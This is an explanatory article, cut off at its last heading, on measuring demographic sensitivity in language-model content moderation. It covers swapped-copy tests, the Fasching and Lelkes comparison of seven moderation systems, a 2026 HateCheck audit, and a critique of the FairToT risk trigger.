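# Detecting demographic sensitivity in language models' content moderation decisions

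## Moderation decisions and demographic cues

Content moderation is the enforcement of a platform's rules on what users post. A person or program checks each message against the rules, and the platform then removes, hides or labels the message, or leaves it up. Large language models now do a growing share of this checking. A model may decide differently on two messages that differ only in the group they name or the dialect they are written in. Its decision on a single message may also change when its instructions give it a different character to play. A demographic cue is anything in the input that signals a group, and demographic sensitivity is a change in the decision caused by such a cue, whether or not the change is justified.

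### From a message to an action

A language model used for moderation takes a written policy and a message, and returns a moderation decision. The decision is either a label, such as "hateful", or a score, usually between 0 and 1, for how likely the message is to break the policy. A platform uses a threshold to turn scores into actions, for example by removing every message that scores 0.80 or above. It can also escalate messages that score in a middle band, which means sending them to a second assessment or a human reviewer.

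The written policy is the newer of the two inputs. Older classifiers learn the rules only through messages labelled by human raters, so changing the rules requires new labels and retraining. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presented two downloadable models that instead apply whatever policy a developer supplies at the time of use. Developers can therefore revise the policy without retraining the model, as Neowin's *OpenAI unveils new open-weight models for AI safety* pointed out. TechInformed, drawing on OpenAI's technical report, noted that classifiers trained on large labelled datasets can still do better on some complex risks, and that the models can take too much computing power and time to run on all content. Because the wording of the policy can also change a decision, a test of demographic cues has to hold the policy fixed.

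In March 2026, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, announced that it would use more advanced AI for enforcement over the next few years and rely less on outside vendors (Meta, 2026). *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (Bloomberg, 2026) reports that the new tools are built on large language models. By the middle of the year, these models had replaced half of all human review requests, according to Financial Times reporting summarised in *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (heise online, 2026). Meta planned for AI to handle nine out of ten moderation tasks for certain types of content by the end of 2026.

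Meta says the new systems make 13 percent fewer mistakes than human reviewers, on average, and find 10 percent more violations. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* that some Meta employees complained to the Guardian that the systems miss nuance, particularly outside English, and take down posts that should stay. Both accounts could be accurate, since the average can improve while the remaining mistakes are concentrated in a small share of messages. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) lists fairness among the things the company evaluates, but the results it gives cover scams, sexual solicitation and impersonation, and do not compare demographic groups.

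Other companies have published little to fill the gap. Gabani (2026), in *Operational Evidence Gaps for LLMs in Fraud Detection and Trust-and-Safety Workflows*, found little public evidence about real deployments and explained that safety teams can hardly publish their methods without helping the people they are trying to stop. The Oversight Board, in *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026), was still inviting public comments in October on how to test and audit these systems and prevent bias in them. The Board reviews Meta's content decisions and has had early, confidential access to the company's new system.

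### Where a cue enters

A demographic cue may come from the group a message is about. "A Muslim family has moved in across the road" contains such a cue, but a person from any group could have written it.

The cue may instead be about the author. "He been working late all week" mentions no group, but its grammar is typical of African American English. A first name or a profile line such as "deaf, lesbian, from Leeds" is also a cue about the author if the platform passes it to the model along with the post.

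A demographic cue can also be a persona in the model's instructions. For example, someone adds "You are a 70-year-old Catholic man from Poland" above the policy and has the model assess the same post by the same author again. Any change in the decision comes from the persona.

A sentence can carry two of these cues at once. "I am a gay man" names a group and identifies the writer as a member of it. If a tester replaces "gay" with "straight" and the score drops, the drop might reflect how the model treats the topic or the writer, and this test alone cannot separate the two. Making the same swap in "He is a gay man" would isolate the effect of the topic.

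### Swapped copies, score gaps and flips

The basic tool for detecting demographic sensitivity is the swapped copy, a version of a message in which only the demographic cue has changed. (Much of the literature calls it a counterfactual.) The score gap is the difference between the scores of the original and the copy. A flip occurs when the label changes, which for a scored message means that the two scores fall on opposite sides of the threshold. Suppose a platform removes messages at 0.70 or above, and a model returns these invented scores:

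| Message | Score | Action |
|---|---|---|
| "The Muslim family downstairs is up to something again." (original) | 0.74 | removed |
| "The Buddhist family downstairs is up to something again." | 0.66 | stays up |
| "The Christian family downstairs is up to something again." | 0.58 | stays up |

The score gap is 0.08 for the Buddhist copy and 0.16 for the Christian one, and both copies flip. If the platform raises its threshold to 0.80, neither copy flips, but the gaps stay the same. At 0.60, only the Christian copy flips.

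A case can therefore look serious by one measure and minor by the other. Scores of 0.05 and 0.35 differ by 0.30 but lead to the same decision at any of these thresholds, while a gap of 0.02 can change the decision on a post that scores close to the threshold. Flips measure what users experience. A gap that causes no flip still shows a tendency in the model that could affect users if the threshold later changed, but gaps can't be measured when a system returns only a label.

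The flip rate is the share of messages whose label changes between the original and at least one swapped copy. A message tested with ten group names has more chances to flip than one tested with two, so rates from studies that use different lists of groups are not directly comparable. Some decisions also change when nothing relevant has changed, so a flip rate is hard to interpret without knowing how often this happens (the noise floor).

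### The origin of the tests

These tests predate the use of language models as moderators. In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017) at Jigsaw, a Google unit, studied a toxic-comment classifier trained on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. Early versions gave "I am a gay man" an unreasonably high toxicity score. The team traced this to the training data, where "gay" appeared in 3 percent of toxic comments but only 0.5 percent of comments overall, so the classifier had learned to associate the word itself with toxicity. To measure the problem, they wrote harmless and toxic sentence templates, such as "I am a … person, ask me anything" and "I hate all …", and filled the blanks from a list of identity terms. They then compared error rates for each term across the resulting 77,000 sentences. Adding 4,620 passages from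 Wikipedia articles, chosen to supply harmless uses of the worst-affected terms, reduced the differences between terms in the false positive rate (the share of harmless sentences marked toxic) by 29 percent, while overall performance barely changed. Adding the same number of randomly chosen passages did not produce this reduction.

Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, measured how much a toxicity classifier's score changes when the identity words in a message are swapped, rather than comparing error rates. Their baseline classifier rated "Some people are gay" 98 percent likely to be toxic and "Some people are straight" 2 percent. Their measure, counterfactual token fairness, is the average absolute gap between the score of a message $x$ and the scores of $n$ copies $x'_1, \dots, x'_n$ with different identity words, $\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}|f(x)-f(x'_i)|$,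 where $f$ is the classifier's score. On short, harmless comments from an internet forum, the average gap was 0.14. The team then retrained the classifier with a penalty for scoring a message and its swapped copy differently. At the stronger penalty settings, the gap fell below 0.01 for the 35 identity words used in training, but for words held out of training it fell only from 0.091 to 0.076 at best.

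### Sensitivity, error and unfairness

A model can be free of demographic sensitivity and still be wrong. Garg and colleagues also tried replacing every identity word on their list with a single placeholder, so that the classifier could not tell one group from another. It then scored "Some people are gay", "Some people are straight", "Some people are Jewish" and "Some people are Muslim" all at 0.61. At the 0.5 threshold the team used elsewhere in the study, all four harmless sentences count as toxic.

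Sensitivity to identity words can also be justified. "That's so gay" uses an identity word as an insult and "That's so straight" does not, so a classifier that scores the first one higher is responding to a real difference. Garg and colleagues examined the errors their most strongly penalised classifier made by ignoring such differences. Among toxic comments with identity words, it missed 83 that the baseline had caught. One of the paper's authors judged that in 27 of these, about a third, the toxicity depended on which group the comment named. The classifier also caught 20 that the baseline had missed, but none were judged to depend on the group named. Whether a particular dependence on identity is justified depends on the moderation policy, and this is harder to decide when the cue concerns the comment's author, as with reclaimed slurs.

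Whether a biased score leads to unfair treatment depends on how the platform uses it. Dixon and colleagues imagined a classifier that scores comments containing "gay" too high, regardless of their content. If a site deletes every comment above a threshold, the bias makes it harder to discuss subjects where the word comes up naturally. If people review all comments before publication, starting with the highest scores, comments containing the word may appear sooner and other comments later. If the site reviews comments in groups and publishes each group at once, the bias may not harm any author. A measured score gap is therefore evidence about the model, but establishing whether anyone was treated unfairly requires examining the rest of the pipeline.

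### Averages, groups and single messages

Studies of bias in moderation often conflate three questions, even though a good answer to one can be useless for answering another: whether a model is biased on average, which groups the bias affects, and which individual messages are at risk.

Averaging signed score changes can hide a model's sensitivity to group names. If naming Muslims instead of Christians raises the score by 0.20 in one message and lowers it by 0.20 in another, the average change is zero, as it would be for a model that ignored the group name. Averaging the absolute changes, as Garg and colleagues did, gives 0.20 and detects the sensitivity, but it discards the direction of each change, so it can't show which group the model treats worse.

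Finding the affected groups requires results broken down by group, such as the error rates per identity term that Dixon and colleagues plotted. In a follow-up, *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019) compared whole distributions of scores between groups, which does not require choosing a threshold beforehand. But equal error rates do not prove that a model ignores group names. Garg and colleagues described the case where two groups appear in entirely different contexts in the data. A classifier could then be right on every message in the data and still fail when the names were swapped.

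Neither kind of result identifies the messages at risk. If the flip rate is 2 percent over 10,000 messages, about 200 decisions depend on a group name, but the rate doesn't show which ones. A platform that wants to escalate those decisions needs a flag, meaning a rule that marks individual messages as at risk. The rule may use swapped copies directly, which requires extra model calls. With twenty group names, the model has to assess every message twenty more times. The rule may instead use a warning sign that requires fewer calls.

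A flag's precision is the share of flagged messages that are at risk, and its recall is the share of at-risk messages that it flags. If 50 of 1,000 messages are at risk and a flag marks 80 messages, 40 of them at risk, its precision is 40/80, or 50 percent, and its recall is 40/50, or 80 percent. Low precision wastes reviewers' time, and low recall leaves vulnerable decisions unexamined. Accuracy would be a poor substitute for either measure, because a flag that never marked anything would be 95 percent accurate in this example but catch none of the at-risk messages.

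Precision also depends on how common at-risk messages are. If only 5 messages in 1,000 are at risk, the same flag, with its detection and false-alarm rates unchanged, finds 4 of the 5 and wrongly marks about 42 others, so its precision drops from 50 percent to about 9 percent. Researchers usually test on sentences chosen because they mention groups, and precision measured on such a set will tend to overstate a flag's precision on ordinary traffic.

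Both figures also require a way to determine which messages were at risk. Researchers may count every message whose moderation decision changes when the demographic cue is swapped, or only those where human judges find the decision wrong. The same flag can score well under one standard and badly under the other.

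## Swapping group names across seven moderation systems

Dixon et al. and Garg et al. tested toxicity classifiers they trained themselves. In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) gave the same sentences to seven existing moderation systems and compared the scores for 125 groups. Their study shows how much the effect of a group name depends on the system.

### Building the sentences

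In this fully factorial design, the researchers listed options for each part of a sentence and generated every combination. A hostile sentence has up to four parts.

| Part | Options | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quantifier | 2 ("All" or "Some") | All |
| Group | 125 | college students |
| Hostile phrase | 54 | are ruining our country |
| Ending | 71 (25 weak incitements, 25 strong incitements, 20 calls to action, or no ending) | and we need to act now before it's too late. |

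Multiplying the options gives 958,500 hostile sentences, or 7,668 for each group. The paper mentions 55 hostile phrases, but its totals only work with 54. Each sentence has 124 swapped copies, one for each of the other groups, made by replacing "college students" with "Muslims", for example. Another 318,750 sentences are positive, such as "Some Lutherans are great people", and 60,000 are neutral, such as "All veterans are okay".

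The group names come from anti-discrimination law, earlier research and platforms' guidelines. They include Asians, women and blind people, but also Republicans, anti-vaxxers, "stupid people", KKK members and many slurs. The hostile set therefore contains sentences like "All Nazis are evil", which few policies would treat as hate speech. A system that scores that sentence lower than the same sentence about Jews is demographically sensitive in a way most people would want.

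### Three kinds of output

Two of the systems are moderation endpoints, classifiers that OpenAI and Mistral offer to other companies over the internet. Four are general-purpose language models. The seventh, Perspective API, is Jigsaw's toxicity classifier.

| System | What it returns | Average score on hostile sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Moderation Endpoint | score from 0 to 1 per category, and a label | 0.943 |
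| Mistral Large | rating from 1 to 10 and a label, when prompted | 0.797 |
| DeepSeek V3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | rating from 1 to 10 and a label, when prompted | between 0.583 and 0.714 |
| OpenAI Moderation Endpoint | score from 0 to 1 per category, and a label | between 0.583 and 0.714 |
| GPT-4o | rating from 1 to 10 and a label, when prompted | 0.569 |
| Perspective API | toxicity score from 0 to 1, no label | 0.514 |

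The prompt asked the general-purpose models to rate a text from 1 (no hate speech) to 10 (extreme hate speech) and to state whether it needed flagging. The researchers left out a definition of hate speech to see each model's own standard. They had first tried ten prompts on 1,000 sentences, ten times each. Each model's responses were highly consistent across prompts and runs (Krippendorff's alpha was above 0.9, where 1 is perfect agreement), so the choice of prompt probably explains little of the disagreement between models. However, this check varied only the instructions, so it didn't measure how rewording the message itself changes the scores.

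The researchers rescaled all the outputs to run from 0 to 1 so they could compare them. They don't give the formula for converting the 1–10 ratings, but it was probably $(x-1)/9$, where $x$ is the rating, because the reported spreads for the general-purpose models are multiples of one ninth and GPT-4o's average for one group is 0.000.

The systems' scores share a scale but measure different things. A 0.5 from an endpoint indicates moderate confidence that a text breaks a rule, while a 5 from GPT-4o indicates moderate severity. Fasching and Lelkes also treat Perspective's toxicity score as a hate speech score. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) criticise this practice in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, because toxicity covers rude language in general, while hate speech targets people for protected characteristics such as race or religion. Some of the spread in the table must come from these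 differences. Comparing two groups within one system avoids most of this problem.

### Where the systems disagree

The standard deviation of the seven systems' average scores was above 0.2 for 98 of the 125 groups. The systems' scores varied least for three slurs, with standard deviations between 0.09 and 0.12. Among broader categories, scores varied most for groups defined by education or by a specific interest (0.311 each) and least for sexual orientation (0.194).

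Sentences about sexual orientation also had a higher average score (0.822) than those about interest groups (0.500). Fasching and Lelkes infer from this that systems recognise hate against traditionally protected groups more readily. The high averages may also explain part of the smaller spread, since scores near the top of the scale have little room to vary.

Hostile sentences about "woke people" produced one of the widest gaps between systems, from 0.417 on OpenAI's endpoint to 0.943 on Mistral's. For Christians, the averages ran from 0.588 to 0.970. Putting the two groups side by side for each system is more informative, because the sentences are otherwise identical:

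| System | "woke people" | "Christians" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Moderation Endpoint | 0.943 | 0.970 | 0.027 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.646 | 0.711 | 0.065 |
| Perspective API | 0.508 | 0.588 | 0.080 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.538 | 0.642 | 0.104 |
| GPT-4o | 0.464 | 0.588 | 0.124 |
| OpenAI Moderation Endpoint | 0.417 | 0.814 | 0.397 |

All six systems scored hostility towards Christians higher, but the size of the effect varied by a factor of about fifteen. Mistral's endpoint gave nearly every hostile sentence a score close to the maximum, which left little room for the group name to make a difference. OpenAI's endpoint used most of the scale. Its large difference could be a bias, or it could reflect a definition of hate speech that covers religion but not political attitudes, and the scores alone are not enough to tell which.

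### From scores to labels

Fasching and Lelkes also examined how high a score has to be before a system flags a sentence. For each group $g$, they fitted a logistic regression, which in its standard form is

$$P(\text{flag}\mid s)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(a_g+b_g s)}},$$

where $s$ is the score and $a_g$ and $b_g$ are estimates for that group. The decision boundary is the score at which the probability of a flag reaches one half, $-a_g/b_g$. Perspective returns no labels, so this part of the study leaves it out.

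The two endpoints each appear to use one threshold for all groups, 0.629 for Mistral and about 0.40 for OpenAI. This doesn't guarantee equal treatment, because the group name may already have changed the score. For the general-purpose models, the threshold varied by group. Mistral Large's was around 0.4 for Christians and "woke people" and around 0.5 for Asians. It would therefore usually flag a sentence rated 5 (probably 0.44 after conversion) if the sentence was about Christians, but not if it was about Asians.

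Mistral Large's boundary was lower for "woke people" than for Asians. That doesn't fit a policy of flagging even mild hostility towards protected groups but tolerating it towards political ones, which could justify a moving boundary. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o had boundaries of effectively zero for two of the slurs, so they flagged nearly every sentence containing those slurs. Mistral Large's boundary for anti-Black slurs was above 0.6, but it often refused to rate sentences with slurs, so the estimate is based only on the sentences it rated.

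The paper doesn't report how often the systems label the same sentence differently, which would be the most useful number for a platform choosing between them.

### Kind sentences and slurs

Positive sentences without slurs mostly had average scores below 0.02, but Mistral's endpoint and Perspective averaged around 0.1, and Mistral's endpoint scored praise of blind people, Republicans and white-collar workers higher still. It gave praise of KKK members and white nationalists more than 0.99, while OpenAI's endpoint gave 0.03 and 0.02. Fasching and Lelkes count these high scores as false positives and infer that Mistral's endpoint relies on the group name while OpenAI's relies on the sentiment of the sentence. The inference seems right, but whether the scores are false positives depends on the platform's policy. A platform that bans praise for violent extremists would want to remove "All KKK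 members are great people", but it is much harder to think of a policy that would justify a raised score for praising blind people.

The systems disagreed more when a positive sentence contained a slur. Across all seven, the average score for such sentences was 0.616 with the most severe anti-Black slur, 0.526 with antisemitic slurs and 0.519 with homophobic ones. For racial slurs, average scores ranged from 0.855 to 0.998 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 0.018 to 0.142 with OpenAI's endpoint. A platform using OpenAI's endpoint with a threshold of 0.40 would leave most of these sentences up.

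### What the templates can and cannot show

Because every group appears in the same hostile sentences, a difference between two groups' averages within one system has to come from the names. The study is strong evidence for such average effects, but it doesn't identify real posts at risk, since nobody posted these sentences and the averages merge thousands of them. The spread of one sentence's scores across group names could serve as a warning sign for that sentence, but the study doesn't use it that way. It also can't establish which system is right, because no people rated the sentences. According to the Annenberg School for Communication's *AI Platforms Are Inconsistent in Detecting Hate Speech*, the researchers are now comparing the systems with human judgements.

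Template tests have also drawn criticism for being fragile. In *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*, Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022) took five templates that Jigsaw used to test toxicity classifiers and wrote 43 rewordings with much the same meaning, for example changing "is a" to "can be described as a". They measured how far a classifier's error rates for individual identity terms departed from its overall rate, and added up the differences. With the rewordings, the total fell from 7.69 to 5.78 for harmless sentences marked toxic, but rose from 1.22 to 2.77 for toxic sentences that the classifier missed. In a similar test of sentiment classifiers, 13 of 40 rewordings changed the conclusion about gender bias, and one reversed its direction. *The Tail Wagging the Dog* (2022), using a different method, found that such choices can change which model ranks as less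 biased.

One response to this criticism is to use many more templates. *CALM* (2023), a bias benchmark, accepts the criticism but attributes much of the problem to test sets with only 10 to 30 templates, and predicts that larger and more varied sets will give reliable results. Fasching and Lelkes use 54 hostile phrases and 71 endings, so no single wording can dominate their averages. But nearly all their sentences have the same structure, "All" or "Some" followed by a group and an accusation. Adding endings doesn't help if systems react differently to other forms, such as a question, a joke or a story about one person.

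In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) replaced terms for marginalised groups with terms for dominant ones in 25,738 template pairs and 9,190 pairs from real posts, then ran both versions through five commercial moderation services. The average effects varied more in the real posts, which the team attributes to the surrounding words. Swaps also changed scores more in harmless sentences than in hateful ones, where other words had already raised the score, so Fasching and Lelkes's hostile sentences may understate some effects. Swapping can also miss bias. Google's service wrongly marked many harmless sentences about Muslims as hateful, yet replacing the Muslim terms made no large difference. The team suspects that related words such as "Islam", which the swap left in place, were responsible.

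Synthetic tests can also make moderation look easier than it is. In Machlovi, Saleki and colleagues' *Towards Safer AI Moderation* (2025), existing moderation models averaged an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 0.92 on AI-written test sentences. On human-labelled text, OpenAI's moderator scored 0.77 and Meta's Llama Guard scored 0.74. The human-labelled set merges ten datasets with different definitions of harm, which probably accounts for part of the drop. Moderation models also make errors on real posts that a group-name template can't reproduce. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026), an average of 38 percent of the tweets with the highest hate scores were offensive but didn't target any protected group.

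### Replaced systems and a 2026 audit

Several of the seven systems have been discontinued or are being phased out. Anthropic retired Claude 3.5 Sonnet on October 28, 2025, according to its *Model deprecations*. Mistral's *Moderate Inputs/Outputs* says that the moderation model used in the study was deprecated on March 31, 2026, and that Mistral now runs a successor. Perspective API will end service on December 31, 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, and a thread on OpenAI's community forum says that GPT-4o will be removed from the company's API on January 14, 2027. OpenAI's moderation endpoint remains in service, and the company's *Deprecations* recommends replacing older moderation models with the family that Fasching and Lelkes tested.

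A system can also change while keeping the same name. *Bye Bye Perspective API* recounts a case in which researchers rescored a standard set of prompts after Jigsaw had silently retrained its classifier. About 10,000 prompts moved from toxic to non-toxic, and only 232 moved the other way. The 2025 numbers are therefore best read as a record of those systems at that time.

*Same Sentence, Different Construct* (Wang and Song, 2026) is the closest counterpart for 2026 models. Wang and Song filled each of 421 templates from HateCheck, a published test suite, with the same seven groups and asked four models for a label and a short reason. HateCheck includes the correct label for every sentence, so this audit can count errors as well as differences. All four models exceeded 95 percent balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on hateful and harmless sentences), but changing only the group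 flipped the label in 10.5 percent of the 325 hateful templates for Hy4 Preview, 6.2 percent for DeepSeek Flash, 2.2 percent for GLM-5.3-Flash and 0.9 percent for MiniMax M3.1 Flash.

To find the groups behind the flips, they calculated an excess error for each group $g$ over the set of templates $T$:

$$\Delta_g=\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t\in T}\Big(e_{tg}-\frac{1}{6}\sum_{h\neq g}e_{th}\Big),$$

where $e_{tg}$ is 1 if the model mislabels template $t$ with group $g$, and 0 otherwise. Most of the excess concerned women. Hy4 missed hateful sentences about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same sentences about the other groups, and DeepSeek 4.4 points more often. Hy4 called "I have so much disdain for these women" a personal dislike, but labelled the version about trans people as hate speech against a protected group. It showed this contrast in its reasons for 22 of the 30 templates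 it missed only for some groups, including women. Such reasons may not reflect how a model actually reached its label, as Wang and Song acknowledge, although they do show that it stated two different standards.

Adding HateCheck's definition of hate speech, which lists sex as a protected characteristic, reduced the gap to 6.7 points for Hy4 and 2.6 for DeepSeek, but both changes were within the margin of error. The definition doesn't list immigration status, and Hy4's excess misses for immigrants rose from 2.9 to 6.7 points. At least in this model, a written policy can thus create a demographic difference by leaving out a group more easily than it can remove an existing one.

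All four models come from Chinese developers, so the audit doesn't show whether current models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google have the same gap. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026), an audit of how models moderate reclaimed slurs, also found that systems still differ substantially.

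## Two variance scores that flag risky inputs: the FairToT system

Ren, Li and colleagues (2026) proposed the FairToT system in *When to Invoke*. It works at inference time, while the model is in use, and leaves the trained parameters unchanged. FairToT inserts several group names into a message and compares the model's scores. If the scores vary enough, it flags the message as risky and prompts the model to assess it again and give every group nearly equal scores.

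The team tested FairToT on implicit hate speech, which expresses hostility through stereotypes, insinuation or coded language. They used GPT-3.5-Turbo and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, both old models by 2026. The weak part of the system is the formula that triggers reassessment, which would miss most of the differences it is meant to catch, based on the paper's own numbers.

### From one sentence to two variances

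Given the message "Immigrants should not be allowed to live here," FairToT replaces the group name with a placeholder, which leaves the template "… should not be allowed to live here". It then fills the gap with each of $K$ group names from a fixed list and prompts the model for the probability that each version is implicit hate speech. The model returns a number between 0.00 and 1.00 with no explanation. FairToT also prompts for the probability of the unfilled template. Ren and colleagues don't explain how the system finds the word to replace, a step that is easy here but harder in a post that names two groups.

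Let $p_{nk}$ be the score of sentence $n$ with group $k$ inserted, and $p_{n0}$ the score of its template. FairToT subtracts one from the other to get the effect of inserting that name:

$$d_{nk}=p_{nk}-p_{n0}.$$

The sentence-level variance $S_n$ measures how far these effects spread across the $K$ groups within one sentence. The entity-level variance $E_k$ measures how far the effect of one group name spreads across $N$ sentences:

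$$S_n=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(d_{nk}-\bar d_n\right)^2,\qquad E_k=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left(d_{nk}-\bar d_k\right)^2,$$

where $\bar d_n$ is the average effect in sentence $n$ and $\bar d_k$ is the average effect of group $k$. FairToT then averages $E_k$ over all the groups to get a single number, $\bar E$.

Subtracting the template's score does not change $S_n$, because it shifts all $K$ numbers by the same amount and leaves their spread unchanged. It does affect $E_k$, because each sentence has a different template score.

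The paper reports its results with two metrics, each given as a mean with a standard deviation. Sentence Fairness Variance (SFV) averages $S_n$ over all sentences, and Entity Fairness Dispersion (EFD) averages $E_k$ over all groups, so the EFD mean equals $\bar E$. The evaluation is somewhat circular because it measures success with the same variances that are supposed to trigger the correction.

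Before any correction, GPT-3.5-Turbo had an SFV between 0.112 and 0.120 and an EFD between 0.142 and 0.165 on Latent Hatred, a collection of tweets from US extremist groups. On ToxiGen, a set of machine-written statements about minorities, the SFV was only 0.028 to 0.049.

### How large a difference sets off the trigger

FairToT combines the two variances into a risk score with equal weights and reassesses the message if the score reaches 0.35:

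$$R_n=0.5\cdot\frac{\min(S_n,\,0.25)}{0.25}+0.5\cdot\bar E\;\ge\;0.35.$$

The cap of 0.25, meant to stop very large variances from dominating the score, never takes effect. Numbers between 0 and 1 have a population variance of at most 0.25, which they reach when half of them are 0 and half are 1. The formula therefore can't produce the variances above 0.25 that Ren and colleagues say consistently corresponded to clear fairness violations on their validation data.

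Dividing by 0.25 still has an effect, because it stretches the sentence-level variance to a scale from 0 to 1 and leaves the entity-level variance as it was. The weights are equal only on paper. Without the idle cap, the risk is $2S_n+0.5\bar E$, so a given change in the sentence-level variance counts four times as much as the same change in the entity-level one. The condition for reassessment becomes

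$$S_n\ge 0.175-0.25\,\bar E.$$

To illustrate the system, the paper gives a sentence that scores 0.88 with "Black", 0.69 with "White" and 0.82 with "Immigrant", and describes this as clear bias. The mean is 0.797, so

$$S_n=\frac{0.083^2+0.107^2+0.023^2}{3}\approx 0.0063.$$

Dividing by 0.25 gives 0.025. With an entity-level variance of 0.15, which is typical of GPT-3.5-Turbo on Latent Hatred, the risk is $0.5\times0.025+0.5\times0.15\approx0.09$. This is about a quarter of the threshold for reassessment, so FairToT would not have reassessed the example from its own paper. Yet a platform that removes messages scoring 0.80 or above would remove the versions about Black people and immigrants and keep the version about white people.

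At the same entity-level variance, a sentence needs a variance of at least about 0.14 to be reassessed. If two of three groups get the same score and the third gets a lower one, the gap has to be at least about 0.79, as with scores of 0.95, 0.95 and 0.16. The model has to be nearly certain that the sentence is hateful about two groups and not hateful about the third.

Longer lists of groups make this worse. If a model treats one of $K$ groups differently and all the others alike, the variance can't exceed $(K-1)/K^2$, which is 0.188 for four groups but only 0.122 for seven. With seven or more names and an entity-level variance threshold of 0.15, FairToT would not reassess a sentence that scored 0 for one group and 1 for all the others. This pattern is realistic, since most of the excess errors in Wang and Song's seven-group audit concerned women. With the 125 groups that Fasching and Lelkes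 used, the largest possible variance from a single mistreated group is about 0.008. A rule based on the largest gap between any two groups would not have this problem.

The trigger would also rarely fire on some of the paper's own data. In one GPT-3.5-Turbo configuration on ToxiGen, the average sentence-level variance was 0.028 and the entity-level variance was 0.189, so a sentence needed a variance of at least 0.128 to set off the trigger. At most 22 percent of the sentences can have reached that threshold, because a larger share would have raised the average above 0.028.

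### What the entity-level term adds

The entity-level term $\bar E$ is the same for every message in a batch, so it can't distinguish which of them are at risk. It only changes the sentence-level variance required to flag a message, which falls from 0.175 when $\bar E$ is 0 to 0.115 when $\bar E$ is 0.239, the highest uncorrected value in the paper. A platform can't calculate $\bar E$ from a single message and would have to estimate it from earlier traffic, but Ren and colleagues don't give a sample size or an update schedule.

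Lowering the bar for a model with widespread bias would be reasonable if $\bar E$ measured widespread bias, but it can be positive even when a model ignores group names altogether. Consider two sentences with these invented scores:

| Sentence | Template | Every group | Effect of inserting a name |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.60 |

All groups get the same score in both sentences, so the sentence-level variance is zero. But each group's effects, 0.00 and 0.60, have a variance of 0.09, so $\bar E$ is also 0.09. This value reflects only how the model reacts to a placeholder. In an extreme case, the template scores 0 and every named version scores 1 in one sentence, while the template scores 1 and every named version scores 0 in the other. Then $\bar E$ is 1, the risk is 0.5, and FairToT reassesses both sentences even though the model treated all groups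 identically.

The measure can also be zero for a badly biased model, because it captures only how much the effect of a group's name varies across sentences. If inserting one group's name lowers the score by 0.80 in every sentence, that group's entity-level variance is zero.

### Five posts from the paper

The paper's appendix contains the scores for five real posts, each with four group names inserted, which is enough to check the formula on actual output. The last column of the table below shows the risk, calculated using the formula in the paper's main text and the entity-level variance of these five posts, 0.097.

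| Post | Template | Blacks | Jews | Muslims | White people | Sentence-level variance | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.01 | 0.160 | 0.369 |
| 2 | 0.87 | 0.22 | 0.45 | 0.67 | 0.01 | 0.061 | 0.171 |
| 3 | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.34 | 0.54 | 0.029 | 0.107 |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.141 | 0.330 |
| 5 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.06 | 0.133 | 0.314 |

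Only post 1 reaches 0.35. If a platform removed everything scored 0.50 or above, whether each of the five posts was removed would depend on the group named, so by that standard the trigger has a recall of one in five. Five posts are far too few to estimate recall in general, but the misses aren't borderline. In post 5, for example, three groups score around 0.90 and the fourth scores 0.06.

Post 4 reads "come together white people or perish". It scores 0.05 with its original group name and at least 0.87 with any of the other three. The paper evaluates only posts labelled as implicit hate, so the model apparently missed the original post but would have caught the three altered versions. Some of the gap may be reasonable, since "come together Muslims or perish" sounds more like a threat from outside than a rallying call. That is a reason to have someone review the post, but FairToT wouldn't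 reassess it because its risk score is 0.330.

Post 3, which claims that "jew hatred is inherent in islamic doctrine", names two groups. Replacing either one changes the claim and can turn the sentence into nonsense, which may explain why its scores differ so much from the others. FairToT checks whether the versions mean the same thing only during the reassessment, after it has used their scores to decide whether to reassess.

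The scores for white people are a real example of consistent bias going unnoticed. In four of the five posts, inserting "White people" lowers the score by 0.80 to 0.87 compared with the template, the largest shift for any group. Yet white people have the lowest entity-level variance, 0.024, against 0.151 for Black people, 0.139 for Jews and 0.075 for Muslims.

The appendix itself reports that all five posts need reassessment, because it replaces the entity-level variance with a different measure. For each group $k$, it calculates

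$$v_k=\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{q_{95}(|d_k|)}{\max_j q_{95}(|d_j|)}+\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{\mathrm{MAD}(d_k)}{\max_j \mathrm{MAD}(d_j)},$$

where $q_{95}(|d_k|)$ is the 95th percentile of the size of that group's effects and MAD is their median absolute deviation, the typical distance from the median. Averaging $v_k$ over the four groups gives 0.860. Half of that is 0.43, which is already above 0.35. FairToT would therefore reassess every message, including one with identical scores for all groups.

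This measure ranks white people as the most affected group, which is an improvement. But it divides each group's figure by the largest one, so it shows only how the groups compare with each other. If a nearly unbiased model had the same tiny spread for every group, each group would get the maximum value of 1, and FairToT would again reassess everything. This trigger also flags everything in the paper's own example, whereas the paper's other trigger flags very little. Ren and colleagues describe the appendix as following their implementation, so the appendix version may be the one they ran.

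### How the team chose the thresholds

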